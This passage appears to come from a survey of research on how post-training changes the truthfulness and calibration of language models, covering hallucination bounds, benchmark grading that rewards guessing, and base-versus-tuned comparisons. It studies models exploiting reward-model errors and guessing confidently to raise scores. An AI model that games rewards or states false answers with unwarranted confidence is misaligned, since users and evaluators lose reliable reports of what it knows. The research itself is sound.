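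Actual training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. It treats the limiting formula as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model.

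A reward model only approximates what raters want, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty gives some protection because it keeps answers close to those of the starting model. The reward model learned from similar answers and is most reliable on them. A larger β strengthens this protection but also reduces any gain in truthfulness.

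### Why error-free text would still produce errors

A model can learn a false answer such as "Sydney" from people who believed it and wrote it down. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none.

The proof is not trivial, because some models never make false statements. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, gives simple examples, such as a model that perfectly matches the distribution of error-free text and a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. A real base model is trained on a finite amount of text and has to assign probabilities to statements outside that text.

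Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the task of telling valid statements from errors. They imagine a test with two kinds of items. Half come from the same distribution as the training text and are all valid, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test under a simple rule: mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that

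error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements above the 1/E line and the share of the training text made up of such statements.

The reason depends on which of two mistakes the classifier makes. It may mark a false statement as valid or a valid one as false. In the first case, the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test errors.

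The classifier may also mark a valid statement as an error because it lies below the line. Valid statements are half as common in the test as in the training text, so the share of the training text below the line is twice the rate of these mistakes. The share of the model's own output below the line is the same to within δ. Very little of the output below the line can be valid, because it includes at most V valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be false. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

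Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The classifier therefore marks every date as an error. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which gives it an error rate of 0.5 on the test. Since every date is below the threshold in both the model's output and the training text, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

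The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it so. If the model puts too much probability above the line, scaling that part down improves its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which this rescaling changes the training loss. Training should therefore remove most of δ if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 because its entire output is a sentence that makes up little of the training text, so the bound does not constrain it.

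### Facts that appear once

How often a base model gets questions like the birthday one depends on its training text, and Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method due to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources should be about people whose birthday never appeared there.

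The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once in its training text. Its errors come from birthdays that never appeared, and we can estimate how common those are from the number that appeared once. For these missing birthdays, a calibrated base model will name a date about as often as the training text would, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. It should therefore give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

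The exact theorem covers facts with no pattern that would help a model work them out. Let s be the share of training examples that concern a fact seen exactly once, N the number of examples, and E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

When s is 20% and there are 10,000 examples, the third term on the right is 0.90 and the bound gives no information. With 100 million examples, that term shrinks to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of roughly s, so the bound cannot be raised much.

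Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so s is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum. This fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong. The theorem fits less well with invented references. Real books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages and in other people's bibliographies, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

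Language models can make errors even when they aren't missing any facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens, since the model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

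These results concern base models. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate. It answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The results suggest that post-training has to treat different errors differently. It can make "Canberra" more probable because the model already gives that answer more than half the time. If the model has no information about a birthday, no reward can make it name the right date for the next unknown person, so the only reliable improvement is to abstain.

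### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks discourage abstaining. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, and the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better as long as p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under any all-or-nothing grading of this kind.

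Now let each wrong answer cost L points. A guess earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so guessing beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)L > 0,

which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above 50%. The table shows the threshold for each penalty that Kalai and colleagues consider, and the average score for answering at two levels of confidence.

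| Penalty L | Answer if confidence is above | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

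On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Developers who rank the models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore evidently came from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

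The mathematics alone does not establish that benchmarks cause models to guess, because that also depends on developers choosing data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this, which is plausible, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in today's models results from it.

All-or-nothing rewards in reinforcement learning have a more direct effect. In the Canberra example, rewarding only truth cut the probability of "I don't know" from 0.05 to 0.01, because abstaining earned no more than answering "Sydney". This did no harm because the model could usually give the right answer. Now suppose the model is asked for the birthdays of a group of obscure people, which it doesn't know. It names a random date 95% of the time and abstains 5% of the time, and nothing in the network distinguishes these people,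 so it must give them all the same distribution of answers. The reweighting formula then applies to each answer's average reward across the group. With β at 0.5 and no penalty for errors, the model still abstains about 5% of the time after training. A penalty of 1 raises that to 28%, and a penalty of 3 to 95%.

This helps only if the network can distinguish people it has information about from people it doesn't. Otherwise the same penalty would also make it abstain when asked for Einstein's birthday.

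Kalai and colleagues propose keeping benchmark questions the same but stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they tried this on four leading models, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose.

### What a probability means after tuning

Training that rewards good answers also changes how people should interpret the model's probabilities. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating a distribution from predicting a good response. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A program that imitates a record of the tosses should write "heads" 70% of the time, but one that has to predict each toss should say "heads" every time. It will then be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it said "heads" only 70% of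 the time.

A third distribution describes the events themselves, and text can misrepresent it. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow because readers take that for granted, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that this biases language models towards calling bananas green. A base model could therefore predict very well what people write about bananas but be unreliable about their colour.

In the Canberra example, the starting probability of 0.55 roughly reflects how often "Canberra" would follow such a question in the text the model imitates. The 0.90 after tuning comes from balancing reward against the penalty. A different β would change that number even though the evidence about Australia's capital stayed the same, so it does not mean 90% confidence that Canberra is the capital.

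Base models' probabilities, though, can often be read as confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a model gives its top answer 70% probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could predict text better by making every wording of that answer a little less probable, and training should produce such an easy improvement. This assumes that the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

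The argument applies to training on next-token prediction, which includes instruction tuning. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a loss of calibration after DPO.

Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They measure calibration by δ, the difference between the model's output and its training text. When facts are unlearnable, a model can avoid errors only if its δ is large, because it would say "I don't know" where the text names a date. Such a model can still be completely honest about its uncertainty.

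Kalai and Vempala proved a limit on hallucination for calibrated models in a 2024 paper. Wagner and Abend criticise that paper for assuming that a model's answers ought to be calibrated. They argue that if accuracy is the goal, a model should always give the answer it has most reason to think correct, whether its confidence is 55% or 95%. The 2026 paper answers part of this objection by treating calibration as something that pretraining produces and later training should partly undo.

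Lost calibration is therefore poor evidence against a real bias towards truth. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and always gives its top answer a probability of 60%. The top answer is right on 60 questions, but if the model samples its answers, it will be right on only about 52, because it sometimes picks the other one. If tuning makes it always give the top answer, its accuracy rises by eight points, to 60%. But the probability of that answer is now 100%, so the gap between probability and accuracy has grown from zero to 40 points.

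Sharpening alone produces this improvement, without any new information about which answers are true. On the 40 questions where the most probable answer was false, the tuned model is now wrong every time.

Loss of calibration is, if anything, evidence against the strictest version of the style-only reading. Rewarding confident answers equally, whichever city they name, does not change the odds between "Canberra" and "Sydney", so a model whose probabilities for the two cities were calibrated before tuning would stay calibrated. If calibration is lost, those odds have probably changed. The change need not favour the truth, however, because rewarding "Sydney" would also spoil calibration.

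Losing calibration can still deprive users of information. A user who asks a question several times can see that a model is unsure if its answers vary between two cities, but not if it always gives the same answer. The tuned model could make up for this by saying that it is only 60% sure. Wagner and Abend regard such explicit statements as the only common use of language models that aims to give the probability of an event. If a model always answers "Canberra" but reports its confidence accurately, the user still has the information they need.

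Even if a model reported its confidence accurately, that would not show that it tells the truth. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% has the largest possible error.

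## Comparisons of released base and tuned models

Since 2022, researchers have put the same questions to models before and after post-training and compared the answers. The results seem to conflict. Some researchers found that tuning made models more truthful, and others found that it made them less truthful. Those who measured calibration mostly found that it got worse after tuning.

### Early results

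Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as base GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. The benchmark's makers had chosen some of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, which could exaggerate the gain, but it was just as large on the rest. Abstaining more often can't explain the gain either, because the answers also had to be informative. On summaries and similar tasks, InstructGPT added information missing from the supplied text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This second result measures faithfulness to the supplied text, which may itself be wrong.

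Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. They also checked the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from outside researchers, who can compare base and tuned versions only where the base version is public.

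Li and colleagues tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, and report that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. This is almost certainly a relative change, because they report another result that way. The average rate at which models failed to recognise immoral actions fell from 56.8% to about 39.3%, and they call this a 31% improvement. The drop is 17.5 percentage points, or 31% of the starting rate. If the TruthfulQA figure is also relative, a model that got 40% of the questions right before tuning would get 30% right afterwards.

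InstructGPT wrote its own answers, while Li and colleagues had their models repeat the correct option from a list, which small models do unreliably. In an example from their appendix, a model asked whether more people are alive today than have died in the past writes the number of the correct option, followed by the text of a false one. A score based on such replies partly measures how well a model can repeat an option from a list.

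Multiple-choice tests also don't let a model abstain, and the preferred replies in the HH data are sometimes evasive. Li and colleagues give an example of a training pair likely to harm truthfulness. Somebody asks for the best-selling candy in the US, and the preferred reply suggests that the user might be more interested in a kind of candy and adds that there's a lot of it. A model that learns to evade questions this way will do badly on a test where it has to pick an answer.

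The two studies also differed in model size and data. The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion parameters and the largest model in the other study about 7 billion, so GPT-3 probably had more facts that tuning could bring out. OpenAI screened its contractors, whereas the HH data is general-purpose and wasn't collected specifically for truthfulness. The reward model that Li and colleagues used picked the preferred reply 69% of the time, but it can't be the main cause of the loss in truthfulness, because most of that loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before the reward model was used. The two results are compatible if one tuning recipe improved truthfulness and the other harmed it.

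### Errors made with high confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger comparison in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked the base and tuned versions of five open models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families and had 7 to 14 billion parameters. They always generated the most probable next token, and a program checked their answers against lists of accepted names.

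The measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and 0.95 or more counted as high. This mean tends to exceed the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a name takes four tokens, the first has a probability of 82% and the other three are then certain. The model gives this answer 82% of the time, but the geometric mean is 0.95.

The table gives their main results. The last column is the number of highly confident errors divided by the number of highly confident answers.

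| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Highly confident errors | Share of highly confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

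Accuracy fell in all five pairs, and highly confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and judged 493 to be real falsehoods, so mistakes by the matching program do not explain the increase. In one case, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987. The capital is Regina, a smaller city.

The tuned Mistral-7B gave 1,366 highly confident wrong answers, about fourteen times as many as the base model's 97. It gave 2.2 times as many highly confident answers overall (5,499, up from 2,475), and each was 6.3 times as likely to be wrong. About one in four of the tuned model's highly confident answers was wrong, compared with about one in 25 of the base model's.

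The prompt allowed only the name of the person, place or thing as an answer. A tuned model that might otherwise have replied that it did not know had to guess, so these figures probably overstate how often users would meet such errors. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues told the tuned models to reply "I do not know" when unsure. This removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's highly confident errors and 35% of its highly confident right answers, so Qwen could evidently distinguish the two to some extent when allowed to abstain. The same instruction removed only 8% of such errors and 3% of such right answers for Mistral-7B.

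### A second set of figures

An appendix to the same paper breaks the results down by benchmark for four of the five pairs, and its numbers do not match the main ones. Adding PopQA and TriviaQA together gives these totals:

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Highly confident errors | Share of highly confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.8% → 47.6% | 63 → 1,630 | 1.1% → 15.4% |
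| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% → 51.4% | 92 → 924 | 1.3% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% → 51.3% | 23 → 672 | 0.3% → 6.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.1% → 56.9% | 113 → 1,130 | 1.3% → 8.7% |

In the appendix, tuning raises accuracy by 10 to 12 points in every pair. Huang and colleagues call the measure there exact-match accuracy. A stricter rule for matching names could lower scores, but the tuned models score higher than in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. The appendix lists 8,973 highly confident right answers and 1,630 highly confident errors for the tuned Mistral-7B, and the paper elsewhere gives exactly these totals for a version that the team had trained further with DPO. One of the two rows may have the wrong label, which might help explain the difference.

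Highly confident errors rise at least tenfold in both sets, so that finding holds whichever set is right. The fall in accuracy depends on which set is right, so until somebody reruns the test, it is weak evidence that tuning makes models less accurate.

### How much sharpening can explain

Sharpening, which makes a model's leading answer more probable, could produce many of these errors without harming the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that a base model's answers at 0.97 confidence are nearly all right and its answers at 0.85 are wrong more often. If tuning raises every confidence but keeps the order the same, the second group can also move above 0.95, and its errors are then counted above that threshold. Training that rewards good answers is also likely to make calibration somewhat worse.

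However, sharpening does not fit all the figures. In the main results for Mistral-7B, tuning added 3,024 highly confident answers and 1,269 highly confident errors, so under sharpening 42% of the additional answers would have been wrong. The base model was wrong on 53% of its answers below the threshold for high confidence. If the additional answers had been the most confident of these, and the base model ranked its answers reasonably well, far fewer than 42% should have been wrong.

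Sharpening also can't change accuracy in this test, because the model always picks the most probable token, and that token stays the same when all the probabilities become more extreme. Accuracy moved by about ten points, down in one set of figures and up in the other, so something else changed the answers.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful here because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their level. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, adding an equal amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

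Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and computed their semantic entropy, which is low when most of the answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones, so agreement between repeated answers was a useful sign of correctness before tuning and almost useless afterwards. This fall in AUROC is better evidence of damage than the count of highly confident errors, because uniform sharpening would leave an exact ranking intact. Resampling a highly confident error reproduced the same false name in about 68% of cases.

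Ten samples give only an approximate ranking, though. If sharpening raises the probability of one answer from 80% to 99.6% and of another from 95% to 99.999%, all ten samples will usually agree in both cases, so the count no longer shows which answer is more probable. Heavy sharpening alone could therefore push this AUROC towards 0.5.

The detailed results close to 0.51 also come from a hard selection of 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. On these, agreement between samples scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The spread of probabilities at the network's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the tuned models' outputs still contained some information about which answers were wrong. This information was of little use, since discarding the least certain fifth of Mistral's highly confident answers raised accuracy on the rest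 only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

### The chat format and the stages of training

Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Huang and colleagues removed the template for three pairs of models to test whether it caused the confident errors.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
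| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase. This is hard to reconcile with the counts, because removing the template eliminated about half of the additional errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. What remains is still 4 to 14 times the base model's total, but the prompts also differed in another way. The base models saw an instruction and two worked examples, about the author of *1984* and the capital of France, while the tuned models without a template saw only the question.

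Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a more controlled version of this test. They used six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They first gave the base and tuned models the same prompt, then gave the tuned models the question again in a chat template. Without the template, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error, so on this test most of the lost calibration came from the change in weights.

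Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six pairs. The most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 58% and whose calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42. A model that put nearly 100% on its chosen option every time and was wrong on 42% of the questions would have about the same calibration error. That looks like very heavy sharpening. Sharpening does not explain the rise in accuracy, which might come only from more practice with exam questions.

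Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions, through its training. Highly confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of highly confident answers that were wrong rose from 4.1% to 8.1%, 11.6% and finally 13.5%. So the increase began before any preference training and continued when the reward depended on a program checking whether the output was correct. The share of all questions answered correctly with high confidence also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6%.

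A second series, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Highly confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The instruction-tuned version answered in full sentences, where many words have good alternatives, and this lowers the geometric mean even if the model gives the name a high probability. Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at the first token alone, where the spread of probabilities shrank at both stages. But when a model answers in sentences, the first token may well be "The", and a high probability for that word has little to do with facts.

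### Where in the network the confidence appears

The logit lens applies a network's final step to an earlier layer to show which token the network would output if processing stopped there. Huang and colleagues used it on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. In the tuned Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the token that was eventually output ranked first from layer 28.4 onward, on average, when the answer was wrong and from layer 27.3 when it was right. The base model's averages were 27.9 and 27.2. Up to layer 26, the top token's score was at most 0.3 above the runner-up's. In the last few layers the gap grew to more than 4, which makes the top token over 50 times as probable as the runner-up.

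The paper concludes that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers. However, any answer with such high confidence must have a large lead at the final layer, so selecting these answers guaranteed that one would appear. The base model's rare highly confident answers developed the same way. The result shows where highly confident answers form, whether right or wrong, but does not isolate what tuning changed. An appendix reports that at layer 16 the tuned model's probabilities were already much less spread out than the base model's, which suggests that tuning also affects the middle of the network.

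When the tuned models gave a highly confident wrong answer on TriviaQA, it was typically a near miss, with the first token of the right answer ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. The models may not have stored the facts for many of the PopQA questions, in which case reranking the tokens would not have produced the right answer.

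A model that lacks the right answer may still be able to tell that its answer is wrong. Linear probes on Mistral's layers separated highly confident right answers from highly confident wrong ones. Their AUROC rose from 0.74 at layer 8 to 0.81 at layer 31, and the figures were almost the same after ten rounds of DPO. Huang and colleagues label the starting model "base", but the test used 2,000 highly confident errors and the real base model made fewer than 100. Elsewhere in the paper, the same label refers to the tuned Instruct version. If it does here, the results show that further DPO left the internal signal almost unchanged, but not how the original tuning affected it.

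### Whether the DPO theorem reaches unseen questions

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why preference training would make models overconfident. For a pair of answers to one prompt, let Δ be the amount by which DPO has raised the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The loss on the pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and its slope with respect to Δ is

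−β σ(−βΔ).

The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. With β at 0.1, the size of the slope shrinks from 0.05 when Δ is 0 to 0.0018 when Δ is 40. The theorem concerns facts that the starting model has not learned, so it assigns both answers about the same probability. Huang and colleagues conclude that training then widens the gap without limit and makes the model certain of its answer.

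The slope is correct, but it doesn't imply certainty. The gap Δ can widen while both answers become less probable. If the preferred answer falls from 1% to 0.1% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.00001%, Δ grows from 0 to 9.2, while almost all the probability goes to other answers. The argument also depends on raters never disagreeing. If they choose the preferred answer only 80% of the time, the opposing gradients cancel when βΔ equals log 4, so the gap stays finite.

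The theorem doesn't cover prompts outside the training data, which include nearly all the test questions. The team's own DPO runs used 3,000 preference pairs, and a check found that only one of the 22,267 test questions overlapped with them. DPO can still affect answers to the other questions through the shared weights, but the proof doesn't establish the size or direction of that effect.

In their experiments, the tuned Mistral-7B started with 1,615 highly confident errors, and one pass through the 3,000 pairs raised this to 1,641. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model (β at 0.2), the total was 1,595, slightly below the starting count. Repeated passes did more harm. Highly confident errors reached 2,409 after eight passes and then dropped to 2,137 after ten, while accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.9%. The top token's lead over the runner-up was still growing between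 the eighth and tenth passes, so the size of that lead can't fully explain the number of highly confident errors.

The team also tried a version of DPO that stops widening the gap once it reaches a ceiling, and sets the ceiling lower when the starting model is unsure. After ten passes, this version made 1,480 highly confident errors and was 47.6% accurate. The two runs had the same starting model and data, so this is good evidence that widening the gap without limit on trained pairs can cause confident errors on other questions if training goes on long enough. This effect explains little of the difference between released base and tuned models, since one pass added less than 2%, and in Tülu 3 the errors had already quadrupled before DPO began.

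### Confidence in an answer and who gave it

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found little sign that tuned models make up for lost calibration by stating their confidence accurately. They asked models how likely each of the four options to an MMLU question was to be correct, one option at a time. When the models replied with percentages, the average calibration error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models using the chat template.

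The researchers then varied who appeared to have given the answer. In one version the option was in the assistant's turn, as though the model had chosen it, and in the other it was in the user's message. The tuned models were more confident in the same option when it seemed to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 when the researchers read off the probability of the token "true".

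Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the model and 135% to 243% for answers attributed to the user. The difference was smaller on TruthfulQA, at 8 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 also had a difference of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

The extra confidence can't reflect whether the answer is true, because the answer is the same in both versions. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead make models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having written an answer as a sign that it had grounds for it. For the multiple-choice questions, though, the researchers inserted the answer themselves, and at least three of the four options were ones the model would not have picked. The wording of the percentage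 prompt also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from the model's conversational role rather than its estimate of the fact. It is unclear whether tuning created this effect, because the comparison covered only tuned models. A base model given a transcript in which a speaker answers a question might also predict that the speaker will stand by the answer.

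### What before-and-after comparisons leave open about cause

A released base model and its tuned version differ in everything the developer did in between. That can include training on millions of example answers and several kinds of reward, and many developers publish only part of their method. If the tuned version makes more confident errors, the cause could be raters who like assertive answers, example answers containing facts the base model never learned, or long training on any narrow set of text. Comparing the two models can't separate these causes, because each would produce the same difference. Developers also choose which version to release based in part on benchmark scores, so a rise in accuracy may partly result from that choice.

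The Tülu 3 series shows when in training the errors increased, but each stage started from the model produced by the previous one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 231 highly confident errors to a model already trained with DPO, and it might have had a different effect on the base model.

Li and colleagues tuned the models themselves, so they knew which data was used. They also estimated how much each training example contributed to the change in truthfulness, by calculating how the model's loss would change if that example were given slightly more weight in training. In supervised fine-tuning of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a few examples seemed to account for most of the change in truthfulness. They propose removing such examples from preference data, but did not retrain a model without them to see whether its truthfulness recovered.

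## Tests of whether tuning changes only style and format

The view that tuning changes only style became popular in large part because of an experiment that used very little training data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (roughly, post-training) only teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use in conversations with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

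In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", researchers from Meta and several universities tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform tone. Human raters judged the model's answers to 300 prompts to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

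A thousand examples can't teach a model many facts, so the result suggests that tuning mostly brings out what the model already knows. However, the hypothesis concerns where knowledge comes from. A model can learn both a fact and the popular mistake about it in pretraining, and tuning could still affect which one it states. Choosing a format may also mean choosing truer text, because reference works contain fewer falsehoods than forum jokes. Zhou and colleagues picked highly rated Stack Exchange answers for training and used one Reddit forum's questions only for testing because its top answers weren't reliable, so their examples taught more than tone.

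Preference votes are a poor test of correctness. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-tuned model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers with LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time.

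### Counting the tokens that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning affects individual tokens. In their token-shift analysis, the tuned model first answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. For each token in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, and check how highly it ranks the token that the tuned model chose. A position is "unshifted" if the base model ranks that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

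Lin and colleagues found that, over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens written by Llama-2-7B-chat were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The tokens outside the top three included "However", "Here", "To", "sorry" and "cannot", and most came near the start of an answer. In one example, the two models agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and on the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge comes from the base model and that tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant.

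The first conclusion is well supported, but the counts are weaker evidence about truth than they seem. At every position the base model sees what the tuned model has already written, which may steer it towards the same answer. If it wrote the whole answer itself, its text would soon differ. If the two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, independent of the other positions, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time.

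The categories can also hide factual corrections. If the base model ranks "Sydney" first and "Canberra" second as the capital of Australia, and tuning reverses them, the position counts as marginal and is included in the 92.2% cited as evidence that tuning changes little.

A single token can determine whether a model answers or abstains. Suppose someone asks when an obscure painter was born, and neither the base model nor the tuned model can answer correctly. The base model usually begins with "She" and goes on to invent a date. The tuned model usually begins with "I" and writes "I don't have reliable information about her date of birth." After "I", the base model may well choose the same remaining tokens. Token-shift analysis would then count one shifted token in a dozen or so, although the answer has changed from an invented date to an honest abstention.

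Suppose a model invents a date in every answer except those that start with "I". If tuning raises the probability of starting with "I" from 5% to 60%, the number of invented dates per 100 answers falls from 95 to 40. Lin and colleagues count tokens such as "sorry" and "However" as stylistic, although they also say these tokens help prevent harmful or inaccurate answers.

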